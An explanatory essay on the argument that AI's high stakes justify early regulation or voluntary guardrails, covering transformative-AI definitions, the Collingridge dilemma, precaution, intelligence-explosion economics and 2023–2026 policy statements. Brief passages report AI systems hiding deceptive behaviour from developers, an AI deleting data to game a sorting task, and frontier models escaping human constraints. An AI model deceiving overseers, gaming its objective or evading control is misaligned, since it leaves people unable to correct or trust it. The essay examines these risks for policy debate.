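# High Stakes as a Reason for Early AI Regulation and Voluntary Guardrails

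## The argument and the ideas it relies on

The stakes-based argument for early AI regulation is that artificial intelligence could do enough good or harm to justify acting before anyone has measured the risks well. In its simplest form, the reasoning is that AI may soon change the world a great deal, the change could go badly in ways that nobody can undo, and some precautions are a small burden by comparison, so governments and companies should start on those precautions now. AI developers, researchers, legal scholars and officials all make versions of this argument. They disagree about which precautions follow from it, and their proposals range from laws that let a regulator block a product to voluntary promises by companies.

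Written out in steps, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. AI may become transformative within years, meaning that it would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did.
2. The effects of such AI could include very large and irreversible harm.
3. Some measures would reduce the chance or the size of that harm.
4. Those measures take time to build, or become harder to adopt later.
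5. Their cost is small beside the harm they would avoid.
6. Therefore some of those measures should start now.

The argument's premises support acting early, but they do not determine which policy to adopt. In their AI governance essay *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock start from five assumptions: transformative AI is a real possibility in the next ten years or so, its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, nobody knows how it will arrive or how best to govern it, it will eventually need some governance, and institutions that can govern well take a long time to build. They conclude that governments should prepare to regulate but hold off on heavy rules. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, shares much of that starting point in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, but he concludes that binding rules should come now.

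A critic can deny any one premise and keep the rest. The claim that AI may become transformative looks modest because it asserts only a possibility. To reject it, a critic has to show that the chance is negligible, not just below one half. Many people do think the chance is negligible, or that nobody can know. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide the debate into "transformationalists" and "skeptics", and trace the split largely to beliefs about history and technological change. The two camps disagree about whether non-biological intelligence is possible, over what period technological predictions make sense, and whether progress will continue as it has in the past, and more technical knowledge would not settle all of these questions.

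A critic can also deny only premise 2, by expecting a transformation that goes well or does damage that societies repair, as they have repaired much else. Howell (2024) disputes the claim that available measures would help. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* argues that regulation built on risk management cannot prevent harm from outcomes that nobody can know beforehand, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns. A critic can answer premise 4 by arguing that legislatures move quickly in an emergency and write better rules once they have seen the problem. Critics of premise 5 will point to the useful products that rules delay and the developers who move to countries with less oversight. *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), a chapter of a Cambridge handbook on AI, rejects the conclusion itself and claims there is an "overwhelming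 case" against regulating AI for existential risks at present.

The argument works only if premises 3, 4 and 5 are all true of the same measure, which is easy to miss. A duty to report safety incidents costs little but may prevent little harm by itself, while a licensing system might prevent a great deal of harm but costs much more. An advocate who cites the low cost of incident reporting and the effectiveness of licensing has not given a reason to adopt either.

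### Transformative AI, frontier models and guardrails

The term "transformative AI" owes its usual definition to Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a more significant one. Because that wording leaves so much to judgement, he added a longer definition, which a technology meets if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

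- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive a transition of that size.
- AI systems that could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs worldwide or for more than half of all wages.
- A technology centred on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

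Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be a looser term than "artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, or "superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every domain. A system good only at forming and testing scientific hypotheses could qualify as transformative if it sped up research enough.

Readers tended to underestimate the scale of change he had in mind, so his colleague Luke Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Muehlhauser added that people who talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean something much smaller.

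Later writers have set different thresholds for transformative AI. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Karnofsky concentrates on AI that could automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, which he calls PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines it as AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. Others use the term for anything as important as electricity, or for the AI already on sale. The choice matters to premise 1 because a looser definition makes the event more likely but lowers the stakes. An argument is unsound if it takes its probability from a loose definition and its stakes from a strict one.

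All of these definitions measure how big a change would be, not whether it would be good. Fisher and Severini treat whether AI will transform society as a question that comes before whether it will help or harm, and they observe that public debate tends to skip to the second question. Open Philanthropy itself had to deal with confusion between the two. In its *AI Program Update* (2025), it renamed its programme on "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" as "Navigating Transformative AI", though the vast majority of the work it funds still aims at reducing catastrophic risk. Premise 1 alone therefore gives no reason to regulate, and if combined with the belief that AI will mostly do good, it gives a reason to develop AI faster.

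A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Lawmakers need a criterion they can check, so they most often use a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which a rule applies. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes large developers publish safety policies and report incidents, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would take just under four months to reach that number. A fixed threshold stops matching the frontier as models advance, and the National Law Review notes that a state agency must review the law's definitions every year and may recommend updates.

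At the federal level, President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 instead told three agencies to develop classified tests of what models can do in cyber operations, and to use them to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). A capability test tracks the danger more closely than a count of training operations does. But a developer can work out the count before training begins, when there is no model to test yet.

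A guardrail is any rule or practice meant to keep AI development or use within safe limits, whether the law requires it or a company adopts it voluntarily. Politicians and executives who call for "guardrails" may mean very different things. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the proposals of three company heads. Amodei wants a federal agency, modeled on the US aviation regulator, that can block a model's release from the start. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, which would begin with voluntary reviews and could later require them for market access. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposes a US-led international forum to certify companies and countries.

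The distinction between voluntary and binding measures can also be unclear. The June executive order is voluntary in form, but Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the executive order sets up official processes, including a government-managed review period before release. A later administration could make these processes compulsory more easily than it could create them from nothing.

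### What "early" can mean

People who ask for early rules may mean rules made before anyone has been hurt. They may also mean rules made when there are warning signs or even some damage, but experts still dispute the cause or scale, or rules made before an industry is entrenched, while companies and their customers can still change course cheaply. Rules on recombinant DNA research were unusually early because they governed the laboratory work itself, whereas earlier law had generally taken effect only once someone proposed an application.

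Whether an AI rule is early depends on the risk it addresses. Amodei writes that Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, showed that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity. If so, a binding rule would come late for cyber risk, after much of the uncertainty has gone. The same rule would still be early for biological weapons, where he thinks risks may soon follow, and for loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them.

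Some advocates think that waiting for visible trouble would fail even if governments then reacted immediately. In a scenario from Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, companies notice deceptive behaviour in their systems and train against it, and the incidents become rarer. Nobody can tell whether the systems have become safe or just better at avoiding detection. The scenario is hypothetical and isn't evidence, but it explains why these writers may think action is worthwhile only before harm occurs and before the risks are certain.

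### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known statement of the timing problem in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Marvin Croy, 1996) quotes the central passages. Collingridge argues that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know that it has or will have these effects, and they must be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it but do not know enough about the harm to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

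Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change the car's design and use, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. Decades later these effects were obvious, but the car had become very hard to change because so many other things depended on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes the early ignorance to the fact that young technologies are still changing and their effects appear only once people have built them into products and spread them through social and economic life.

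Advocates of early rules often cite the dilemma, but it only partly supports them, since it equally implies that early rule-makers do not understand what they are regulating. Amodei uses both parts of the dilemma. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 the exact form of the risks was unclear, so legislation risked creating pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers, and Anthropic supported transparency laws instead. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules.

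Collingridge had no faith in better forecasting. He advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, stress the related advice to keep several technical options open so that society does not come to rely on any one of them. Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, which is the kind of prediction Collingridge had ruled out. He answers that knowledge comes by degrees, and that with most technologies people are somewhere between knowing nothing and knowing too late. If he is right, the dilemma does not settle when to regulate AI, because that depends on how much people already know about it and how quickly it is becoming hard to change.

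### The precautionary principle and irreversibility

Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off preventing serious harm. The principle comes from environmental law and has weak and strong forms.

The standard source for the weak form is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" to prevent environmental degradation. Suppose a factory's waste is probably killing a fishery, and a filter would stop it. Under Principle 15, the government may not refuse to require the filter merely because the proof is incomplete, but it may still refuse if the damage is minor or the filter costs too much.

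The strong form dates from January 1998, when 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others met at Wingspread, a conference centre in the United States. Their statement, which the Science and Environmental Health Network published in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The harm need not be serious or irreversible, and the core sentence includes no cost test. The statement also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, so the factory's owner would have to show that the waste was harmless before releasing any.

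The two forms lead to different AI laws. The weak form would support requiring cheap incident reports without waiting for proof of catastrophe. The strong form would require developers to prove a model safe before release. Amodei's proposal falls between them because it would make testing before release mandatory but let the government block a model only after finding an unacceptable risk in one of four named areas.

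Some legal scholars go further than either text. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that precaution is already a general principle of international law and that the human right to life obliges states to regulate AI's potential existential risk. The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, reaches a similar policy through maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He accepts that regulation could still be unjustified if it impeded benefits that outweighed the harms.

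Harm is irreversible when no later effort can restore what people have lost, as when a species goes extinct. Such harm is a particular problem because societies make most technologies safe by trial and error, which works only if they survive the error and can act on it. A small-scale example in AI is the release of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a developer cannot recall the copies once it has published them. On the largest scale, Muehlhauser suggests that AI's effects may be more or less "locked in" well before they arrive, in which case the last chance to change course could pass without anyone noticing. Rules can also become locked in, and Winter and Bullock count badly designed rules among the risks of acting too early. This is one reason writers on both sides appeal to option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

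### Five positions

Five positions in the debate respond to these ideas. Supporters of binding rules want legislatures to impose enforceable safety duties on frontier developers now. A second group would start with transparency laws and stronger public institutions, then set safety standards when the risks are clearer. Supporters of voluntary guardrails want companies to adopt safety practices without waiting for the law to require them. Sceptics reply that the stakes are too uncertain or exaggerated to justify special rules. Advocates of faster development agree that the stakes are high and conclude that delay is the greater danger.

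## How developers and commentators argue that AI may transform the century

People in all five camps have to decide how seriously to take the claim that AI could transform society within decades. Its supporters argue from what would happen if machines could do research, from the long history of economic growth, and from the recent pace of AI progress. They also compare AI with earlier technologies to convey how large the change could be. Someone can reject one of these arguments and still accept the claim because of another.

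### Machines that design better machines

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gives the classic version of the first argument. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

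Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he was not issuing a warning. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the famous passage usually leave out that opening and Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good had written that the explosion could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race. By 1998 he still accepted the same mechanism but suspected that the word "survival" in his opening line should be "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

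The weakest step is the word "unquestionably". A machine may be able to design a better machine and still find each improvement harder than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when the process would speed up by itself. They measure algorithmic efficiency by how little computation a developer needs to train a model to a given level of ability. A gain in efficiency affects later progress in two ways. It makes the next improvement easier or harder to find, and it makes AI systems more capable, so that they help more with the research. Suppose efficiency rises by 1%. Call the direct effect on the pace of new improvements *a* per cent, and the rise in AI capabilities *b* per cent. Then let *c* be the percentage by which a 1% rise in capabilities speeds up research. Progress accelerates without any extra staff or chips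 if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

If *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.5, the total is 0.8 and progress gradually slows. If AI systems became useful enough to raise *c* to 1, the total would be 1.2 and progress would speed up. Economists have found values well below 1 in traditional industries such as farming and semiconductors, where only the direct effect operates.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that for AI progress to feed itself, each one-unit gain on a standard index of model capabilities would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. The actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising. On this estimate, AI progress is not yet feeding itself but could start to do so soon.

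In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen after AI took over all AI research and development. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They name four things that could hold progress back: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. On diminishing returns, they cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for a quantity that must exceed 1 for a growing AI workforce to outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. At those values, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half if no other bottleneck appeared.

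That proviso matters a great deal. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed, and they have no direct evidence on how much slow processes would matter. Their result is compatible with the 9% estimate, which describes research that people still largely direct, though that is changing. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, which show that the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes fully automated self-improvement as "not inevitable", while the company's co-founder Jack Clark told Axios that he thinks an AI model will probably train its own successor by the end of 2028. The evidence now supports the claim that an explosion is possible, which is weaker than Good's claim but enough for the stakes-based argument.

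### Past jumps in economic growth

Karnofsky argues in *The "most important century" blog post series* on his blog, Cold Takes, that the world economy's steady growth of a few per cent a year in living memory, which can make talk of an explosion sound far-fetched, is recent and misleading. For most of history, more food meant more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas produced more food. One of his diagrams starts with eight people and eight units of food. Each person has an idea that raises output by half, which brings it to about 205 units (8 × 1.5^8). That feeds 205 people, who have 205 ideas. The loop broke a couple of centuries ago, when extra output began to make people richer instead of more numerous. Karnofsky argues that AI systems that could do research would restore it, because an economy could turn extra output into more AI researchers.

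If the loop runs freely, growth speeds up over time. Ben Garfinkel, who questions this idea in his essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, states it as the hypothesis that until the twentieth century the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the economy. Under that rule, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next two take 500 and 250, so an endless series of doublings fits into 2,000 years. David Roodman of Open Philanthropy built a model of long-run growth on this pattern, and its projected output became infinite during this century. Real output cannot be infinite, so the projection means only that the old pattern would have to end in something very unlike steady growth.

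Data on early economies are poor, and scholars dispute whether growth accelerated gradually. It may instead have come in separate phases of foraging, farming and industry, each with its own rate. Karnofsky replies in *A note on historical economic growth* that growth in phases would also allow for another jump. The economist Robin Hanson extrapolated from such phases in 2000 and found that the world economy might double every two weeks or less in the next one. But there have been only two earlier transitions, and Karnofsky admits that there is no strong reason to expect a third to follow the same pattern. The growth record gives good reason to doubt that growth must stay at 2% or 3% a year, but it is poor evidence that AI in particular will cause the next jump.

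Karnofsky thinks the series is weakest on another question, which he raises in *Weak point in "most important century"*: what would happen if AI could automate 99% of research but not the rest? AI systems might be able to propose experiments but not run them, or to run them but not get permission. If a tenth of the work still took as long as before, research could go at most ten times faster, even if AI did everything else instantly. Amodei gives the example of drug approval, which typically takes seven or eight years in America or Europe. He expects AI to discover so many drug candidates that they overwhelm the approval system unless regulators reform it.

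Karnofsky responds that AI would not have to automate the whole economy. It might be enough for AI systems to develop ever more efficient computers, solar panels, and mining and manufacturing robots, since each would help to produce more of the others. He concedes that he has not shown how they would do this. He also acknowledges, in *"Most important century" series: roadmap*, that no established field of experts studies these questions. Forecasts accordingly differ widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion of 30% annual growth with economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate, which works out at about 0.12 percentage points of growth a year from AI.

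### Extrapolating from recent progress

Amodei relies on a much shorter period of history. Researchers have found that AI models improve in a regular way as developers train them with more computation, a pattern known as scaling laws. The best-tested laws describe how a model's error in predicting text falls. Amodei reads them more broadly, as predicting an exponential rise in general cognitive ability, and writes that more than ten years of evidence supports them. He expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if they hold for another year or two.

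The phrase combines two claims: that a model could outperform the best human experts, and that its owner could run a vast number of copies. Amodei imagines 100 million copies, with 10 million assigned to military strategy, 10 million to drone manufacture and so on. The second claim is better supported. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level AI researchers cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer could already run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ.

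It is less clear whether models will reach that level across most fields. The best systems of 2023 could complete only AI research tasks that take a person seconds, and Chan and colleagues write that current ones complete tasks that take experts hours or days. They also note that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve, and that success on benchmarks does not always translate into useful work. A scaling law for prediction error does not show at what point a model can run a laboratory or manage an army's supplies. Amodei's inference from the scaling curve to the "country" is therefore a judgement, though the last few years have made it easier to defend.

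Past forecasters have often extended a curve too far. Fisher and Severini recall that in 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, a forecast that SuperintelligenceRecord's *I. J. Good* lists as a failure. Sceptics argue that most growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. But Theodore Modis, a leading advocate of S-curves, expected internet use to level off at around 72%, and in the United States it has since passed 90%.

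Some reasons for expecting an early plateau have also weakened. Acemoglu argued in 2024 that AI systems learn mostly from what people do, and so would not do better than people. In mathematics and coding, developers now have models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed, which removes that limit wherever a computer can check the answer. His objection remains stronger in biology, because feedback there comes from slow and costly experiments.

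Fisher and Severini also distinguish between people who think AI will inevitably transform society and people who think it probably will. Believing it inevitable requires certainty about how technology will develop, which Fisher and Severini compare to faith. The belief is also unnecessary for policy, and it may do harm, because companies and states that think somebody is bound to build such AI have a strong motive to build it first.

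### Fire, electricity, the industrial revolution and nuclear weapons

Comparisons with earlier technologies convey how large AI's effects might be more than they provide evidence that those effects will occur. Each comparison also suggests a way to govern AI, sometimes one the speaker does not want.

Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, has called AI more profound than fire or electricity. People learned to manage fire largely by suffering from it, and many cities tightened their building rules after large parts of them burned down. The comparison with fire suggests making policy by trial and error, which would not work if AI caused irreversible harm. Electricity took decades to raise productivity, and governments control it mainly through standards for wiring, appliances and power companies. Someone who expects AI to spread like electricity therefore has less reason to hurry, and more reason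 to regulate how hospitals and banks use AI than how developers train it.

The industrial revolution brought enormous gains, but governments were slow to deal with the damage. *Of course the government should regulate AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) observes that regulation of technology almost always arrives after the harm. People had identified black lung disease in coal miners by the mid-nineteenth century, but the American federal government did not begin to oversee coal dust until 1969. Supporters of early rules can fairly cite the miners who died in between. Opponents can answer that no legislator in 1800 could have written a sensible law about steam power in general, and that the useful laws dealt with specific dangers such as dust.

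The comparison with nuclear weapons suggests the strictest policies, such as state control of materials, inspections and treaties. Amodei uses it to describe military power, and writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the diplomat Ahmet Üzümcü cite nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that people have governed before. Stan (2026) reports in *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules* that the British foreign secretary Yvette Cooper urged governments not to wait for an "AI Hiroshima" before acting. The history gives these speakers less support than they need, because states agreed on most nuclear controls only after Hiroshima. AI also poses a different physical problem, because bomb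 material is scarce and hard to make, while anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them. The chips needed to train a frontier model are scarce, though.

Speakers often use one comparison to convey the stakes of AI and another to choose a policy. Amodei compares the scale of AI's effects to nuclear weapons and the industrial revolution, but he models regulation on aviation. Aviation became safe partly because investigators could study each crash and manufacturers could fix the fault before many more people died. If an AI failure could be as bad as nuclear war, regulators might not get to learn from a series of smaller failures first. Amodei answers that the aviation model suits the present stage, and that later systems may need rules closer to those for nuclear materials.

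### Open letters and testimony, 2023 to 2025

These arguments reached a wide public in 2023. In March, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter. In it, the institute asked AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The signatories, who included Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, argued that because advanced AI could be a profound change in the history of life on Earth, people should plan for it with matching care. No leading laboratory announced a pause.

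Altman compared the possible effect of AI with that of the printing press when he testified before a US Senate subcommittee on May 16, and warned that if the technology went wrong, it could "go quite wrong". He proposed a new agency to license the most capable models, backed by safety standards and independent audits. The printing press is an awkward precedent for licensing AI, since historians mostly regard the licensing of presses as censorship.

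Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the heads of the three companies then leading the field. The statement left out how likely extinction was, how it might happen and what anyone should do about it, and this brevity helped people who disagreed about much else to agree on it.

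The developers' warnings proposed no policy, and officials supplied their own. Within two weeks, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, put forward proposals towards global governance of AI and presented them as a response to the warnings. Fisher and Severini object that he treated the statement as the settled view of experts, when experts disagree about whether human-level AI is coming and whether it would be dangerous. Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and described himself as "mildly depressed".

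The statement of October 2025 was far more specific. Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, summarises it as a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk*, lists the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice among the signatories. The signatories of the 2023 letter had asked for a pause with a minimum length, whereas the 2025 statement set conditions for ending a ban. This put the burden of proof on developers, much as the strong form of the precautionary principle does. Neither condition has an agreed test, and nobody has specified how many scientists make a consensus or what evidence could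 show that a system more capable than its examiners is controllable.

### Commentators and public figures in 2026

Martin Wolf, the chief economics commentator of the *Financial Times*, is unusual in granting much of the sceptics' case before he asks for rules. In a June 2026 column republished by The Irish Times, he cites an International Labour Organization finding that only 3.3% of the world's jobs are in the group most exposed to generative AI, and he notes that electricity took a long time to raise productivity. Yet he concludes that "uncertainty justifies readiness, not complacency". He would not leave the matter to companies because, even if Anthropic wants to slow down, it cannot control its competitors. He therefore wants AI tested before release, as medicines are, under a global agreement.

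The comparison with medicines needs more argument than he gives it. A drug trial works because the maker names a disease, gives the drug to some patients and not to others, and compares the results. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses to test. Testers can look for particular dangers, such as help with a cyberattack, but they cannot show that a model is safe in the way a trial can show that a pill lowers blood pressure.

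In his October 2026 article *When AI is subject to less regulation than your fridge*, former British attorney general Richard Hermer calls AI an existential risk to humanity and says there is only limited time to address it. He writes that nobody would let a manufacturer sell a toaster with a 10% chance of electrocuting its owner, so the case for slowing frontier AI until people can manage the risks is "blindingly obvious". Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had given a similar figure for the chance of human extinction within ten years, quoted in Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*.

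Hermer is right that societies tolerate only much smaller dangers from ordinary products than the 10% risk given for AI. But that 10% is a personal judgement, not a measured failure rate like a toaster's, and Hermer himself says that nobody knows the precise risk. Customers can also replace a faulty toaster with a safe one, and its maker's rivals cannot endanger them by continuing production. To justify a slowdown, Hermer would need to show that it would reduce the risk and that the main developers in America and China could be brought to join it. He at least recognises the second problem, since he calls for international coordination.

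Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. In October, according to Catholic World News, he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, and that the world needs institutions to apply ethical principles it mostly knows already. This case for guardrails does not depend on any forecast, because if it is wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, it is wrong even if AI never changes the economy much.

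Good's idea has also appeared in official Chinese writing. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay is evidence that concern about loss of control extends beyond Western laboratories, but it doesn't show whether China would accept limits on its own developers.

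### From high stakes to guardrails

Because AI's importance does not by itself favour regulation, people have drawn very different conclusions from it. Good initially took it as a reason to build the machine sooner. Altman asked for licensing in 2023, but by October 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times column, he was calling for a "lighter touch" and saying the world should accept some bad outcomes for the sake of the benefits. Karnofsky ends his series with a "Call to Vigilance" instead of a call to action, because he thinks many possible actions could make matters worse. He recommends actions that look good under almost any assumptions, and otherwise getting into a position to act later.

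Many public statements don't address this difficulty. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) treat company leaders' warnings as grounds for urgent work on international law. The warnings are some evidence that the danger is real, since the leaders know the technology well, although critics suspect their motives. But they are not evidence that a treaty would reduce the danger, or that its benefits would exceed its costs, because AI developers have no special knowledge of governments and institutions.

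Chan and colleagues do more to connect the stakes to a policy, and they lay out each step clearly enough for critics to dispute it. They accept that an intelligence explosion may have mild effects, because AI might stay narrow, experiments and supply chains might slow progress, and AI might speed up safety research too. But they argue that progress during an explosion would outpace ordinary lawmaking, so governments must prepare measures beforehand and bring them into force as evidence arrives. They put reporting requirements ahead of restrictions because most of that evidence will be inside the companies, which use new systems internally first. A critic can still doubt that governments would read the reports correctly or act on them in time.

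Another way to close the gap is to name a specific harm. Persuasion's *We Need An AI Regulator* argued in June 2026 that advocates had been unable to say clearly what regulation was meant to prevent until models could break into computer systems. That is a little unfair, since Anthropic and others had spoken of biological weapons and loss of control for years. But now that models have demonstrated that they can break into protected systems, lawmakers have something they can test for before release, and they can ask which agency should do the testing.

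## The case for binding safety rules now

Supporters of binding rules want a public authority that can order a frontier developer to test a model, fix it or keep it off the market. Opponents often reply that nobody can measure the risks this authority would be meant to prevent. Supporters answer that governments have acted on serious dangers before without exact figures, and some add that the evidence of danger from AI-assisted cyberattacks already exists.

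### Acting on a risk that nobody can quantify

Tokson imagines government scientists telling the head of an agency that a new technology could do enormous harm to civilians. They cannot put a number on the risk, but most researchers in the field think the technology is likely to be very dangerous. Tokson thinks only an extreme libertarian would have the agency wait for precise figures. Officials already act on estimates and guesses about climate change, pandemics and genetic modification, though he concedes that the uncertainty about AI is greater.

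Tokson was answering Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who had argued on their blog, AI Snake Oil, that estimates of extinction risk have too little support to guide policy. Tokson replies that experts can estimate the risk by assigning a probability to each of its parts and multiplying them. In most extinction scenarios, developers build AI that is far more capable than people, the AI does not share human goals, and it then displaces humanity. Each part has some precedent. Computers already beat people at chess and Go. Researchers trained one AI system to sort data quickly, and it learned to delete the data because that was quickest. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate.

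Multiplying the probabilities works if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but it also multiplies the errors. Suppose someone puts the three steps at 40%, 25% and 50%, which gives 5%. The true figure is about 0.6% if every guess is double what it should be, and 40% if every guess is half what it should be. Breaking the risk into steps lets critics see which guess they disagree with, but it does not produce a number that a regulator could rely on.

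The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that, because the basic case for danger is plausible and the stakes are high, anyone who concludes that there is nothing to worry about needs "very strong evidence". People who dismiss the danger, he writes, cannot describe a method that reliably controls even today's general-purpose systems. He adds that nobody knows when AI will match human experts, and that before ChatGPT was released, most AI researchers, including him, thought its level of ability was decades away. Laws, regulators and treaties take years to set up, so a government that waits until the date is clear may start too late.

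Bengio does not expect companies to solve the problem on their own. A developer that takes a risk with everyone's safety keeps the profit and bears only part of the possible loss. Bengio compares this to fossil fuel companies and to drug makers in the days of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Existing law may not be enough either. Companies find loopholes and legislators close them afterwards, but he doubts that people would get many attempts against an AI that is cleverer than the best lawyers. New safety laws would have the same problem, since they would also contain loopholes. Bengio accepts that rigid rules would not work well, and he prefers laws that state principles and let a regulator adapt them.

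He demands strong evidence from people who dismiss the danger. That does not show that any particular law would help, and an opponent could just as well demand strong evidence that a proposed law will do no damage. Choosing between the two demands requires comparing the harm from wrongly dismissing the danger with the harm from passing a damaging law.

### How likely a catastrophe has to be

Suppose that a rule costs *c*, a catastrophe would cost *L*, and the rule would remove a fraction *r* of that loss. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, the expected loss without the rule is *pL*. With the rule, society pays *c* for certain and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. The rule is worth its cost when the expected saving, *prL*, is larger than *c*, which means when

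*p* > *c* / (*rL*).

Suppose a rule costs 1, a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, and the rule would remove a fifth of that loss. The rule is then worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above 1 / (0.2 × 100), or 5%. Anyone who rejects it on grounds of cost has to be more than 95% confident that the catastrophe will not happen. If the loss would be 10,000, the required confidence rises to 99.95%. This is the best justification for Bengio's demand, but it depends on how much of the loss the rule would remove. If the rule removed only a fiftieth of a loss of 100, the threshold would be 50%, and a critic could reject the rule while thinking that catastrophe was quite likely.

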